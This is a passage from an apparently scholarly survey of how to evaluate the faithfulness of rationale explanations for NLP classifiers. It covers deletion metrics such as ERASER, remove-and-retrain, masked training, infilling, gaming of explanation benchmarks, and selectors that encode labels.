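Soft deletion also changed the ranking of methods. DeepLift, which compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a blank input, ranked fourth of five methods by hard comprehensiveness (0.372) but first by soft comprehensiveness (0.561). The size of this disagreement surprised Zhao and Aletras. DeepLift ranked last by both hard and soft sufficiency, so it is unclear from the new scores whether it is a good method. Zhao and Aletras treat higher soft sufficiency as better, but *Evaluation Metrics*, the documentation for another evaluation toolkit, EvalxNLP, marks lower values as better.

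A more basic problem is that the results depend on the size of the importance scores as well as their order. Larger scores keep more of the text in the sufficiency test and remove more of it in the comprehensiveness test, which usually improves both results. A method that gave every token a score of 1 would keep the entire text in one test and delete all of it in the other, getting perfect results on both without identifying any important words. To compare methods fairly, researchers must first put their scores on the same scale, for example by making each method's scores add up to the same total.

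## Why deletion scores can mislead

Both ERASER scores depend on how a classifier responds to text with words removed. Deleting "acting is truly superb" from the film review leaves "The plot is thin but the". For a classifier trained on complete reviews, this is an out-of-distribution input, meaning one unlike its training data. In the earlier example, the deletion lowered the probability of "positive" from 0.90 to 0.35. The probability may have dropped because the model relied on the deleted words, or because it responds erratically to broken text.

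An experiment with images shows how much accuracy a model can lose because altered inputs look unlike its training data. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, took a network that classified 76.7% of test photographs correctly and replaced a random 90% of the pixels with an average colour. Accuracy fell to 0.5%, but new networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.5%. The remaining pixels therefore contained enough information to classify most of the photographs, and most of the first network's drop in accuracy came from the unfamiliarity of the input.

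Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, think this argument needs strengthening. For one trained model, they say, the change in words clearly caused any fall in confidence. Their concern is what determines the model's response to that change. Suppose a classifier learns the sentiment of single words, and a researcher tests it by replacing a word with the mask token, a placeholder for hidden words. The classifier's training data never included this token, so its output for the token depends largely on accidents such as the random numbers that training started from. But people who read that a word was important expect this to reflect something the model learned from data.

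Deletion scores also depend on how the words are removed. Hase and colleagues removed random words from short texts in five ways and measured the loss of accuracy. On film-review sentences, cutting the words out, as ERASER does, lowered RoBERTa's accuracy by up to 4.7 points more than blocking the model's attention to them. Replacing the words' representations with zeros lowered BERT's accuracy by up to 10.5 points more than using mask tokens. For ordinary classifiers, the researchers recommend blocking attention or using mask tokens.

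### Retraining on the altered data

Hooker and colleagues' remedy is ROAR ("remove and retrain"). They compute importance scores for every training and test image, replace a given share of the highest-scoring pixels, and train a new network from scratch on the altered images. If the scores identified the pixels that matter, the new network should be less accurate than one trained on images with random pixels removed. They train five times per setting because results vary between runs. Testing 18 scoring methods on three datasets required 540 altered datasets. Several popular methods did no better than random scores.

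ROAR can give misleading results when a text contains repeated evidence. If a review contains both "superb" and "great", a retrained model can classify it without "superb", even if the original model relied on that word. In *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021) adapted ROAR to text and addressed this problem by repeatedly masking some of the highest-scoring words, retraining the model and recomputing the scores. They tested four scoring methods on eight datasets and found that a method's faithfulness depended on both the model and the task.

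A more basic drawback is that retraining tests a new model instead of the one that made the predictions. This made a large difference in a small test by Hooker and colleagues, who generated data with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the label, and fitted a linear model. They then removed the features in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 uninformative ones. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it stayed level until they began to remove the informative features.

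Hooker and colleagues take this as a success for ROAR, because only retraining exposed the bad ranking. But their formula adds a shared source of noise to all 16 features, so the original model could use the 12 uninformative ones to subtract noise from the other four. It would then depend on all 16, and the fall in accuracy without retraining would describe that model correctly. ROAR showed which features held information in the data, rather than which ones the original model used.

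The retrained model can also learn from the positions of the gaps, as *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out for missing pixels. In text, if a scoring method picked words near the end of positive reviews and near the start of negative ones, the model could infer the label from the gaps. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found another problem. They altered importance scores for images without using the model or the data. This cannot add information about the model, yet ROAR results often improved. They trace this to a bias towards blurry masks. It is unclear whether ROAR has a similar bias for text, such as one towards long runs of words.

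### Training one model on whole and masked texts

Hase and colleagues avoid a second model by also training the classifier on texts with missing words. For every training text, they add a copy that has the same label but keeps only a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the words. This doubles the number of texts in each training step. It lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 points on six datasets, but raised accuracy on texts with missing words by up to 22.9 points.

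The ERASER scores changed too. The table shows results for LIME, with BERT as the classifier.

| Dataset | Comprehensiveness, ordinary training | Comprehensiveness, masked copies | Sufficiency, ordinary training | Sufficiency, masked copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| BoolQ | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.02 | −0.02 |
| Evidence Inference | 0.48 | 0.34 | −0.16 | −0.15 |
| FEVER | 0.34 | 0.22 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
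| MultiRC | 0.40 | 0.29 | −0.05 | −0.06 |

Comprehensiveness fell on every dataset, while sufficiency changed much only on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. Hase and colleagues see this as evidence that strange inputs had inflated the scores. That probably explains part of the change, but the two columns describe different models. A classifier trained on fragments must predict from whatever words remain, so it may spread its reliance over more words, which would legitimately lower its comprehensiveness scores.

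The search experiments are better evidence. One method tried random sets of words, using up to about 1,000 runs of the model, and kept the set with the best score. With an ordinary SNLI classifier, its average sufficiency score was −0.02, so it could usually find a fragment that left the model about as confident as the full text did. With the classifier trained on masked copies, its average was worse, at 0.15. Apparently, many of the fragments that scored well with the ordinary classifier were inputs it had not been trained to handle.

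Training on masked copies could also change the ranking of methods. With ordinary training, Anchors, a method that looks for words that almost always lead to the same prediction, had a better sufficiency score on SNLI than LIME (0.12 against 0.20, where lower is better). After training on masked copies, LIME had the better score (0.27 against 0.31 for Anchors).

In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) extend the idea to any amount of masking. They leave half of each training batch unchanged and mask a random share of the words, from 0% to 100%, in the other half. RoBERTa lost no accuracy on their 16 datasets but needed about twice as many passes through the training data. The larger version sometimes failed to train properly on two synthetic tasks.

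They also check whether the masked texts are still unusual inputs for the model. They record the range of values inside the network when it processes randomly masked texts, then test whether texts masked by importance produce values outside that range. This check is needed because importance scores select particular words, so the resulting texts differ from randomly masked ones. Only models trained with masking passed consistently. Passing doesn't prove that the masked texts are normal inputs, because this kind of statistical test can't rule out a difference it failed to detect.

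To measure faithfulness, Madsen and colleagues masked the words that a method scored as most important, a few at a time, and recomputed the importance scores after each step. They then compared the model's accuracy with its accuracy under random masking. On film-review sentences, the average gap was 12.2 points for a gradient method and 51.6 for leave-one-out, which scores each word by how much the prediction changes when that word alone is masked. Much of this difference came from the sign of the scores. Leave-one-out can separate words that support the label from words that count against it, so masking its top words can push the model towards the opposite label. When they ignored the sign, the leave-one-out gap fell to 16.6 points.

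Unlike ROAR, both kinds of masked training let a researcher test the same classifier that makes the predictions. But this only helps if the developer deploys the specially trained classifier. If a hospital already uses an ordinary one, a new version trained on masked texts is a different model, and its scores reveal little about the old one. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines importance scores as faithful only if they predict the effects of altering the input and the model's training has prepared it for those alterations. By that definition, nobody could show that an explanation of the hospital's existing classifier is faithful by deleting words.

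### Replacing words instead of deleting them

Another option is to leave the model alone and make the altered text look more normal. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, compare deletion with infilling, which replaces the words outside the rationale with words from other texts in the dataset. They exclude replacement words that strongly indicate a label. They then calculate how much of the model's signal survives:

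share retained = (s(r) − s(∅)) / (s(x) − s(∅))

Here s is the model's output for the predicted label on three inputs: the altered text containing the rationale (r), an empty text (∅) and the full text (x). In the paper's example, the rationale for "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" is "gorgeous" and "seductive". The full text scores 0.78 and the empty text 0.50. When the other words are deleted, the rationale scores 0.72 and retains 79% of that difference. When they are infilled instead, the input becomes "gorgeous a seductive an", which scores 0.61 and retains 39%.

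Basu and Chakraborty repeat the calculation with 50 random sets of words, each the same size as the real rationale, and report how often the real rationale scores better. One random set should score better than another about half the time, so a rate near 50% means that the importance scores were no better than chance. The table shows three results for attention.

| Model and dataset | Win rate, deletion | Win rate, infilling |
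|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, e-SNLI | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Llama 3.2, IMDB | 71.3% | 91.8% |
| Qwen 2.5, e-SNLI | 77.3% | 77.5% |

In the first result, the same rationales look good under one test and worse than random under the other, but this was also the largest gap. In 23 of the 28 comparisons for attention, both scores fell on the same side of the 55% threshold that Basu and Chakraborty use for positive evidence. They recommend reporting both scores and treating the gap as a measure of uncertainty. This seems sensible, particularly as infilling has its own faults. "Gorgeous a seductive an" is not natural English either, and words borrowed from other reviews can still carry some sentiment.

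Comparing with random rationales is useful even without infilling. Attention and gradient scores did worse than random in 18 of 56 deletion tests on English datasets, though in half of those 18 their win rate was between 45% and 50%, close to chance. Basu and Chakraborty also scored the steps of language models' written reasoning in 120 settings and compared the win rates with an ERASER-style score. The two disagreed in 53 settings, and in 49 of those only the ERASER-style score was favourable. Removing almost any step lowered the model's confidence, so a large fall did not show that the chosen steps mattered more than others.

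Soft deletion, which zeroes out part of each word's representation, was also an attempt to avoid strange inputs. It is doubtful that this works, because classifiers aren't ordinarily trained on partly erased words, and replacement with zeros did badly in Hase and colleagues' comparison. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) fixes soft deletion's other weakness, the advantage it gives to methods with larger importance scores, by raising every score to a power α chosen so that all methods have the same average score. In the FRESH example, the ten scores average 0.10, and taking their square roots (α = 0.5) raises the average to 0.29. In the paper's tests on Llama and Mistral models, no method was consistently best on the corrected sufficiency score.

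### Raising the scores without changing the rationales

If a model treats altered texts differently from ordinary ones, someone can exploit the difference to raise its scores. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) did this in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* to show how far ERASER's scores can rise without improving the rationales. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being useful once people optimise for it.

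They built a wrapper around an ordinary BERT classifier. A second BERT model first decides whether the input is a complete text, a rationale for a particular label, or a complement for a particular label. With two labels, this makes five cases. The wrapper then acts as follows:

- If the input is a complete text, the original classifier handles it as usual.
- If it is a rationale for "positive", the wrapper outputs a probability of 1 for "positive".
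- If it is the complement of such a rationale, the wrapper outputs 0 for "positive".

On the Movies reviews, the labels and rationales for complete texts stayed the same. The table gives scores for rationales containing 10% of the words. Lower sufficiency is better here, as in ERASER, whereas Hsia and colleagues reverse the sign.

| Source of rationale | Comprehensiveness, original | Comprehensiveness, wrapped | Sufficiency, original | Sufficiency, wrapped |
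|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Random | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.06 | −0.12 |

Random rationales with the wrapper beat LIME without it on both scores. The paper gives identical figures for random rationales on Movies and BoolQ, so one set may be a copying error. But on MultiRC, random rationales with the wrapper scored 0.75 on comprehensiveness, while LIME without it scored 0.31.

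Comprehensiveness had more room to improve than sufficiency. Before wrapping, the classifier gave its predicted label an average probability of 77.7% when it read only the complement (the text outside the rationale), where the ideal is 0%. When it read only the rationale, the average was 85.8%, fairly close to the ideal of 100%.

A short calculation shows the limit on both scores together. Let c be the probability of the predicted label on the full text, p the probability on the rationale and q the probability on the complement. The comprehensiveness score is then c − q and the sufficiency score is c − p. Since a lower sufficiency score is better, the natural way to combine them is to subtract it:

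comprehensiveness − sufficiency = (c − q) − (c − p) = p − q

The deletion score, p − q, cannot exceed 1 because probabilities lie between 0 and 1. For "acting is truly superb", it is 0.94 − 0.35 = 0.59. A perfect wrapper reaches the limit of 1 by making p equal to 1 and q equal to 0. With LIME on BoolQ, Hsia and colleagues' wrapper scored 1.00, compared with 0.16 for the original classifier.

The trick works because c, the probability on the full text, cancels out of the combined score. Once the full text has determined which label to look at, the score depends only on the model's outputs for two fragments that it would never receive in normal use, so anyone who controls those outputs can set the score. Training on masked texts would not prevent this, because a text full of gaps is still easy to recognise.

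Hsia and colleagues conclude that the scores are unsuitable as benchmarks. Their experiment supports this, because people try to raise their scores on a benchmark, and the experiment raised scores without changing the rationales. It is much weaker evidence about classifiers that nobody designed to score well. Ordinary training does not reward a classifier for recognising complements (inputs with the rationale deleted) and outputting zero for them, so a high comprehensiveness score for such a classifier needs another explanation. An obvious candidate is that the classifier relies on the deleted words.

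Even when nobody cheats, the scores can guide the choice of rationale. Hase and colleagues' best search method looks directly for the words with the best score. On an ordinary BoolQ classifier, it reached a comprehensiveness of 0.73, compared with 0.52 for LIME. Some of that gain may come from finding words the model relied on, and some from finding deletions that happen to disrupt its prediction.

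Scores that measure agreement with human rationales can mislead in the same way. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (Schuff, Adel and colleagues, 2022) studied ten systems from a public question-answering leaderboard. The leaderboard's overlap scores correlated poorly with people's ratings of the explanations and became less informative the more the field used them.

### Whether different tests agree

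If deletion scores carry information about ordinary models, they should at least distinguish real importance scores from random ones. Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, tested how well six measures do this, a property they call diagnosticity. For each model and dataset, they used 8,000 pairs of real and random scores, with the real ones coming from LIME, gradients and similar methods. The table averages the results over three datasets. The CNN is a simpler network than BERT.

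| Measure | BERT | CNN | Average model runs per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7% | 75.5% | 5 |
| Sufficiency | 73.6% | 75.1% | 5 |
| Does the probability rise as words return, least important first? | 73.3% | 74.9% | 87 |
| Do more important words have larger effects? | 66.9% | 71.0% | 87 |
| Share of words to delete before the label changes | 67.6% | 64.0% | 39 |
| Does deleting the top word change the label? | 8.1% | 10.5% | 1 |

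ERASER's two scores did best, rating the real importance scores better about three times in four. The last measure did badly mainly because deleting one word rarely changes the label, so most pairs are tied.

This is reasonable evidence that the ERASER scores are informative, but it has two weaknesses. First, Zhao and Aletras found much lower rates for ordinary deletion, which suggests that the result depends on the models and methods tested. Second, two of the six scoring methods that Chan and colleagues used, LIME and leave-one-out, have a built-in advantage because they also work by removing words. This is less of a worry because the other four use gradients.

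The measures often disagreed about individual texts. For the review "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well", leave-one-out ranked first of four methods and LIME last by sufficiency score, but LIME ranked first and leave-one-out last by the share of words needed to change the label.

Better inputs would not remove all such disagreements. Shanklin and colleagues add a third measure to their four-feature example, infidelity, which tests whether importance scores correctly predict the change in output when each feature is removed by itself. The explanation with a perfect infidelity score selects features 1 and 2, but it is the worst of the three candidates on both ERASER scores. An explanation can correctly predict the effect of removing each feature separately and still miss the two features that matter most together.

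The best check of these scores would be a model whose reasons are already known. As a small check, Basu and Chakraborty report four cases where gradient scores picked "a" instead of words like "gorgeous", and both deletion and infilling gave a win rate of 0%. But this assumes that the model used "gorgeous", as a person would expect, and they did not establish that independently. Their examples of faithful explanations are simply cases with high win rates on both tests.

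A more convincing test is to plant a known reason for the prediction in the data. Madsen and colleagues describe 2022 work by Bastings and others that inserted artificial shortcuts into real datasets and checked whether importance scores picked them out. But Madsen and colleagues argue that results for a model trained on altered data may not apply to the model and data of interest.

*A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) edits what a language model has learned instead. For a question about the capital of France, it creates one version of the model that treats Berlin as the answer and another that treats London as the answer. For the first version, a good measure should score an explanation that mentions Berlin as more faithful than one that mentions London. According to Basu and Chakraborty, the study found that no single measure works across all tasks. The study was designed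 largely for written explanations, because random text cannot serve as a sensible unfaithful explanation. It is therefore only indirect evidence about scores for extracted rationales.

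## How a selector can pass its own prediction through the rationale

A select-then-predict model always gets a perfect sufficiency score, because its predictor receives nothing except the rationale. Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models*, describe a model of this kind whose rationales explain nothing. Its selector contains an ordinary classifier, which reads the full text and makes a prediction. If the prediction is positive, the selector keeps the first word of the text. If it is negative, the selector keeps the first two. The predictor only has to count the words. For "The plot is thin but the acting is truly superb", there are two possible outcomes:

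| Hidden prediction | Mask | Rationale | Predictor's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 1000000000 | The | Positive |
| Negative | 1100000000 | The plot | Negative |

In this example of encoding, the selector passes on the label through its choice of tokens, and the predictor can read the label without using the tokens' meaning as evidence. The model is exactly as accurate as the hidden classifier, so "The" is a sufficient rationale for a positive label, but it isn't a reason to call a film good. If the reviewer had written "awful" instead of "superb", the rationale would probably have changed to "The plot", and a reader might have concluded that the plot was the problem.

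Penalising evidence left outside the rationale would not help. The selector could add "acting is truly superb" to the rationale, and the predictor could still check only whether the second word was included. Zheng and colleagues point out that the longer rationale would make the problem harder to notice.

In another version, the selector keeps the three most positive words if the hidden prediction is positive and the three most negative words if it is negative. It finds them by comparing each word's numerical representation with those of known positive and negative words. For the film review, it might select "acting", "truly" and "superb" if the prediction is positive, and "plot", "thin" and "but" if it is negative. Either rationale would look sensible. But if the hidden classifier predicted "positive" only because the review contains "but", the reader would still see "acting", "truly" and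 "superb". A single network could learn to imitate both the classifier and the word choice, so the hidden step would not be visible in the model's design.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that a rationale explains a prediction only if people understand how the selector chose it. They compare a rationale to the representation that an image classifier computes just before its final layer. That representation also determines the output and places similar images close together, but researchers rarely treat it as an explanation because they don't understand the network that computes it. The comparison is a little unfair because people can read a rationale and judge whether it supports the label, though this tells them about the words rather than the model.

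### Trojan explanations and dominant selectors

Jacovi and Goldberg use the term "Trojan explanation" for a rationale that carries information in a way its reader would not expect. They give three examples:

- The mask itself reveals the label, as in the word-counting model. The selector could also pick from the start of the text for one label and from the end for the other.
- The tokens reveal the label through an arbitrary rule, such as commas for one label and full stops for the other, or the number of capital letters.
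- The selector leaves out all evidence for the other labels, and the predictor falls back on a default label.

A rationale can also mislead without any such code. Jacovi and Goldberg invent a film review: "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." Suppose "Iran" is more strongly associated with negative reviews in the training data than "disappointed", since people also write "not disappointed". Suppose also that the selector has learned to imitate human rationales, and that people avoid giving "Iran" as a reason. The selector can then classify the review as negative because of "Iran" but select "disappointed". If "Iran" were changed to "Hawaii", the prediction would become positive.

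If the selector picks "disappointed" only when it has already classified a review as negative, the predictor can infer the label from that word as accurately as from "Iran". Jacovi and Goldberg call this a dominant selector. The model appears to predict only after selecting a rationale, but the selector has already made a prediction by then.

This matters to someone who wants to dispute a decision. In another invented example, a long product review describes a book holder as nice, sturdy and a little expensive, and a model predicts "positive" after selecting only the word "nice". A user who suspects that sturdiness didn't affect the decision can't check this from the rationale, because the selector read the whole review. Jacovi and Goldberg propose making the first prediction openly and selecting supporting text afterwards.

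They also tested whether real masks reveal the label by training a recurrent network to predict a model's decision from its mask alone, without the words. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions, with a dash where they could not get a model to train.

| Dataset | Chance | Lei and colleagues | Bastings and colleagues | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST (two labels) | 50.0 | 59.7 | 62.8 | 52.2 |
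| IMDB | 50.0 | 69.1 | – | 54.2 |
| Elec (product reviews) | 50.0 | 60.8 | – | 58.4 |
| AGNews | 25.0 | 41.4 | 42.4 | 35.4 |
| Evidence Inference | 33.3 | 33.5 | – | 38.9 |
| 20News (news topics) | 5.0 | – | 9.5 | 11.1 |

The masks clearly contain information about the decision. On IMDB, the 2016 model's mask alone was enough to predict its decision 69% of the time. Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge that this does not prove the predictor used that information. The pattern could also arise without the selector encoding a prediction in the mask. If unhappy reviewers tend to put their verdict at the end, a selector that chooses words only for their relevance will pick later words in negative reviews. A mask also reveals how long the text is, and the chance figures assume that a model predicts every label equally often. Running the same test on masks from human rationales would have shown how much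 of the effect arises without such encoding.

FRESH was closer to chance than the jointly trained models on four of the six datasets. This is consistent with joint training encouraging encoding, because FRESH fixes its importance scores before the predictor starts to learn. But FRESH's masks still contained some information. Its scores come from a classifier that was given the full text, so they can reflect that classifier's prediction.

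A second test tried to predict a model's decisions using only the rationale's length, its number of capital letters and its counts of a few punctuation marks and symbols. On IMDB, these features correctly predicted the 2016 model's decisions 57.8% of the time, compared with 51.2% for the same features of the full text. Across all models and datasets, the gain ranged from about 1 to 7 points. This is weak evidence for an arbitrary code, especially as rationale length was one of the features.

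### Why one selected token can be enough

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, prove that joint training can favour encoding. Their result covers models trained to minimise a prediction loss plus a penalty that grows with the number of selected inputs, which can be words, pixels or measurements. If there are no more labels than inputs, and the full input always determines the label, a model that reaches the optimum of this objective selects at most one input.

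In the proof, each label gets its own mask. There are enough masks because, with D inputs, D masks select exactly one input and one selects none. The selector works out the label from the full input and chooses that label's mask, and the predictor looks up which label the mask stands for. This makes the prediction loss as low as possible, so selecting more inputs would increase the penalty without improving the predictions.

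The ten-word film review has 11 such masks, and the selector needs only two. If the label is uncertain, the selector can use more masks to tell the predictor how confident to be. With up to two selected words, the film review has 1 + 10 + 45 = 56 masks, and a 145-word beer review has 10,586. The argument depends on the predictor being able to see where the gaps are. If a model joins the selected words together instead, the selector has to encode the label in the number of words or in which words it picks.

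Jethani and colleagues showed that the selector in L2X, a joint method from 2018, can pass its own prediction through the rationale in practice. They trained L2X on images of handwritten digits and let it select one of the 784 pixels in each image. It identified 96.0% of the digits correctly, compared with 97.8% for a classifier that saw the whole image. The brightness of a single pixel is not enough to distinguish ten digits, so the selector must have recognised the digit and passed it on through the pixel's position.

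The same objective encourages models to leave out inputs that determine which other inputs matter. For example, if a patient with chest pain has an abnormal level of troponin, a sign of heart damage, a doctor should look at heart scans to judge the risk of death. If the level is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful. The selector can read the troponin level and select only the appropriate image. The predictor can then infer whether the level was normal from which image it received. Jethani and colleagues prove that the best solution under their assumptions leaves out troponin, even though it matters for every patient.

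Jethani and colleagues tested this on artificial data with 11 inputs, where the sign of the eleventh determined which of the others affected the label. L2X selected the eleventh input in 24% to 62% of cases, depending on the dataset. INVASE, another joint method, selected it in 38% to 47%. According to the theory, a perfectly trained model would never select it. The researchers attribute these selections to incomplete training and, for L2X, to a selection limit that left room for the extra input.

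### Testing rationales with random masks

Jethani and colleagues propose to detect encoding with a separate evaluator called EVAL-X. During its training, a coin flip decides whether to keep or hide each input:

maximise E[log q(y | x masked by r)], where each entry of r is 1 with probability 0.5

Here q is the evaluator's probability for the correct label y. Because the coin flips do not depend on the input or the label, the evaluator can't learn anything from the pattern of gaps and has to learn how the visible inputs themselves relate to the label. A researcher then gives it the selector's rationales and compares its accuracy with that of the model's own predictor. If the rationale for the film review is "The", the evaluator should be close to 50% confident in each label, while the word-counting predictor is certain. The ROAR method, which removes inputs and retrains the model, would miss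 this because the retrained model could learn the code.

The researchers also built REAL-X, a select-then-predict model whose predictor trains on random masks in the same way. The selector learns to choose inputs that work well with this predictor, but the predictor never learns from the selector's choices, so the two cannot develop a code together. To check that any improvement came from this change, they compared REAL-X with BASE-X, which uses the same training techniques but trains the two stages jointly. The results on handwritten digits were:

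| Method | Accuracy, own predictor | Accuracy, EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

All four methods do well when judged by the accuracy of their own predictors, but only REAL-X's selections contained enough visible evidence for the evaluator. BASE-X sometimes represented a digit by selecting a few pixels or none. In the artificial data, REAL-X selected the eleventh input every time, but it also included more irrelevant inputs than BASE-X or INVASE did.

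In recognising an enlarged heart on chest X-rays, L2X's accuracy was 75.0% with its own predictor but 54.0%, close to guessing, with EVAL-X. Two radiologists ranked the four methods' selections for 50 X-rays by whether they showed enough to make the diagnosis. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and the next best, BASE-X, had 2.29. These rankings are evidence that REAL-X's selections are more plausible, rather than more faithful.

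EVAL-X has a practical weakness with long texts. An evaluator trained on random halves of a 500-word review gets about 250 words each time and almost never just ten. A short rationale is therefore out of distribution, and low accuracy could partly reflect that. Jethani and colleagues compared the evaluator with 2,048 separately trained models, one for every possible selection, and found similar results, but they used only 11 input features, few enough for random masks to cover every selection.

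Hsia and colleagues, whose wrapper inflated the ERASER scores, found a way around EVAL-X too. They first let an ordinary classifier label each film review in the Movies dataset. Then they selected the words in the review that were most typical of the predicted label, meaning those with the highest ratio of frequency under that label to frequency under the other. The selection depended on the classifier only through its label, so it contained no information about how the classifier had reached it. A predictor could recover the label from the selection every time, which gave an accuracy of 92.5%. EVAL-X's accuracy depended on the number of selected words:

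| Words selected | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVAL-X accuracy | 61.5% | 77.6% | 83.7% | 89.4% | 91.7% | 92.4% |

Jethani and colleagues said only that encoding should cause a sharp decline, and Hsia and colleagues set the cut-off at 10%. With that cut-off, ten words were enough for encoding to go undetected.

Someone with access to the evaluator could do better still by searching each review for one word that makes the evaluator output the desired label. Hsia and colleagues also tried this without access, using the votes of four models they trained to imitate the evaluator. With 100 words, the real evaluator's accuracy was 91.0%, compared with 92.5% for the model's own predictor.

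The experiment with typical words closely resembles the reasonable-looking model of Zheng and colleagues. Its rationales contain evidence for the label. "Superb" is more common in positive reviews, so EVAL-X correctly predicts "positive" from it. But EVAL-X cannot detect that another classifier chose the label first, possibly without using "superb". A good EVAL-X result therefore rules out a code based on meaningless words, but not a selector that predicts the label first and then picks words that support it.

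### A formal definition of encoding

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, give a definition that covers both cases. Let v be a set of positions, x_v the words at those positions, and E_v a variable that is 1 if the selector picks exactly those positions and 0 otherwise. The selector encodes if, for some of the rationales it produces,

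q(y | x_v, E_v = 1) ≠ q(y | x_v)

The right-hand side is the probability of the label given the words. The left-hand side is the probability of the label given the words and the fact that the selector chose them. If knowing about the choice helps to predict the label, the choice contains information about the label beyond what the words provide.

Suppose half of all reviews beginning with "The" are positive, but nearly all of those where the word-counting model selects only "The" are positive. The model then encodes. The definition also applies when the selected words are good evidence. If 91% of reviews containing "superb" are positive, but 99% of those where the selector picks "superb" are, the selector has used other parts of the text without showing them. A selector that always picks the first sentence does not encode, because its choice never varies.

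Puli and colleagues use a small example to test the existing scores. It has three inputs, a, b and c, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. If c is 1, the label equals a 90% of the time. If c is 0, the label equals b 90% of the time. A selector that shows a when c is 1 and b when c is 0 always shows the input that matters, but it hides c. Someone who knows only that a is 1 should give the label 1 a probability of 0.7, because a is irrelevant half the time. Someone who also knows that the selector chose a should give it 0.9.

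ROAR gives this selector the best possible score because the remaining inputs contain no information about the label. Puli and colleagues make the same criticism of FRESH, but they describe FRESH as a test of the text outside the rationale. For FRESH, Jain and colleagues trained their predictor on the rationale itself.

EVAL-X does somewhat better. Puli and colleagues prove that the selector with the best possible EVAL-X score never encodes, a property they call weak detection. But EVAL-X can still rank a selector that encodes above one that doesn't. They therefore propose a new score, STRIPE-X, which subtracts a penalty for encoding:

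STRIPE-X = EVAL-X − α × I(E_v; y | x_v)

Here EVAL-X is the average logarithm of the evaluator's probability for the label, so values closer to zero are better. The last term is the mutual information between the selector's choice and the label once the words are known, and it is zero only if the selector does not encode. Puli and colleagues set α to 20. For the example with three inputs, the scores work out as follows:

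| What the selector shows | Encodes? | EVAL-X | Mutual information | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The relevant input and c | No | −0.33 | 0 | −0.33 |
| The relevant input only | Yes | −0.44 | 0.10 | −2.48 |
| c only | No | −0.69 | 0 | −0.69 |

If a length limit allows only one input, EVAL-X gives the higher score to the selector that encodes. STRIPE-X gives it to the selector that always shows c, which does not encode, even though c alone does not help to predict the label. With a large enough α, any selector that does not encode will score higher than any that does. STRIPE-X is therefore good for detecting encoding but questionable for choosing a rationale. A user might reasonably prefer a selector that shows "superb", chosen with some hidden help from the context, to one that always shows the first word. STRIPE-X also depends on estimated probabilities, and Puli and colleagues warn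 that poor estimates can cause mistakes.

The example also shows a limit of REAL-X. When Puli and colleagues allowed it only one input, it left the switch out of its selection in at least 80% of cases in a simulation. In a task with pictures of cats and dogs, where a coloured patch determined which picture mattered, it left out the patch every time. Jethani and colleagues found no such problem, but their REAL-X could select as many inputs as it needed, whereas most text experiments impose a length limit. Training the predictor separately prevents the two stages from developing a shared code, but the selector can still use information that a tight length limit keeps out of the rationale.

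Puli and colleagues also looked for encoding in rationales from the language model Llama 3. Each review gave one adjective after "My day was" and another after "the movie was", then ended with either "that is it" or "oh wait, reverse the adjectives". The prompt asked for the sentiment towards the film and all the words the model had used to choose it. In more than 70% of cases, Llama 3 selected the adjective that described the film but not the ending, which determined which of the two adjectives that was. The STRIPE-X score was −2.78, far below −0.69, the value for a rationale with no information and no encoding.

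This counts as encoding under the definition, which covers every choice that depends on informative text outside the rationale, whether the cause is a secret code or ordinary brevity. A person might also mark only "hollow" and take the rest of the sentence for granted, and many human rationales would probably count as encoding. The omission can still mislead, because a reader who sees only "hollow" could wrongly conclude that the ending did not matter.

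### Filling the gaps with random values

More recent work tries to keep joint training but remove the information carried by which inputs are left unselected. *Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) studies inputs that matter only by being above or below a threshold. Suppose a shop sells ice cream whenever the temperature is at least 25°C. A jointly trained model that replaces unselected values with zero can hide the temperature on every warm day. The predictor learns that zero means "warm", so the model predicts perfectly while treating the temperature as unimportant on those days.

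Ellinson and colleagues proved that a model can omit such an input at least as often as its more common side occurs, without predicting any worse. If both sides are equally common, this is half the time. They tested several methods on the kind of artificial data that Jethani and colleagues had used, where the eleventh input is equally likely to be positive or negative. INVASE identified this input as important in about 51% of cases, very close to the theoretical figure, and L2X did so in about 58%. The eleventh input accounted for almost all the inputs that INVASE missed in these tests. REAL-X identified it every time.

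Their own method, Hide&Seek, replaces unselected values with random draws from the data instead of zeros:

z_j = m_j x_j + (1 − m_j) x̂_j

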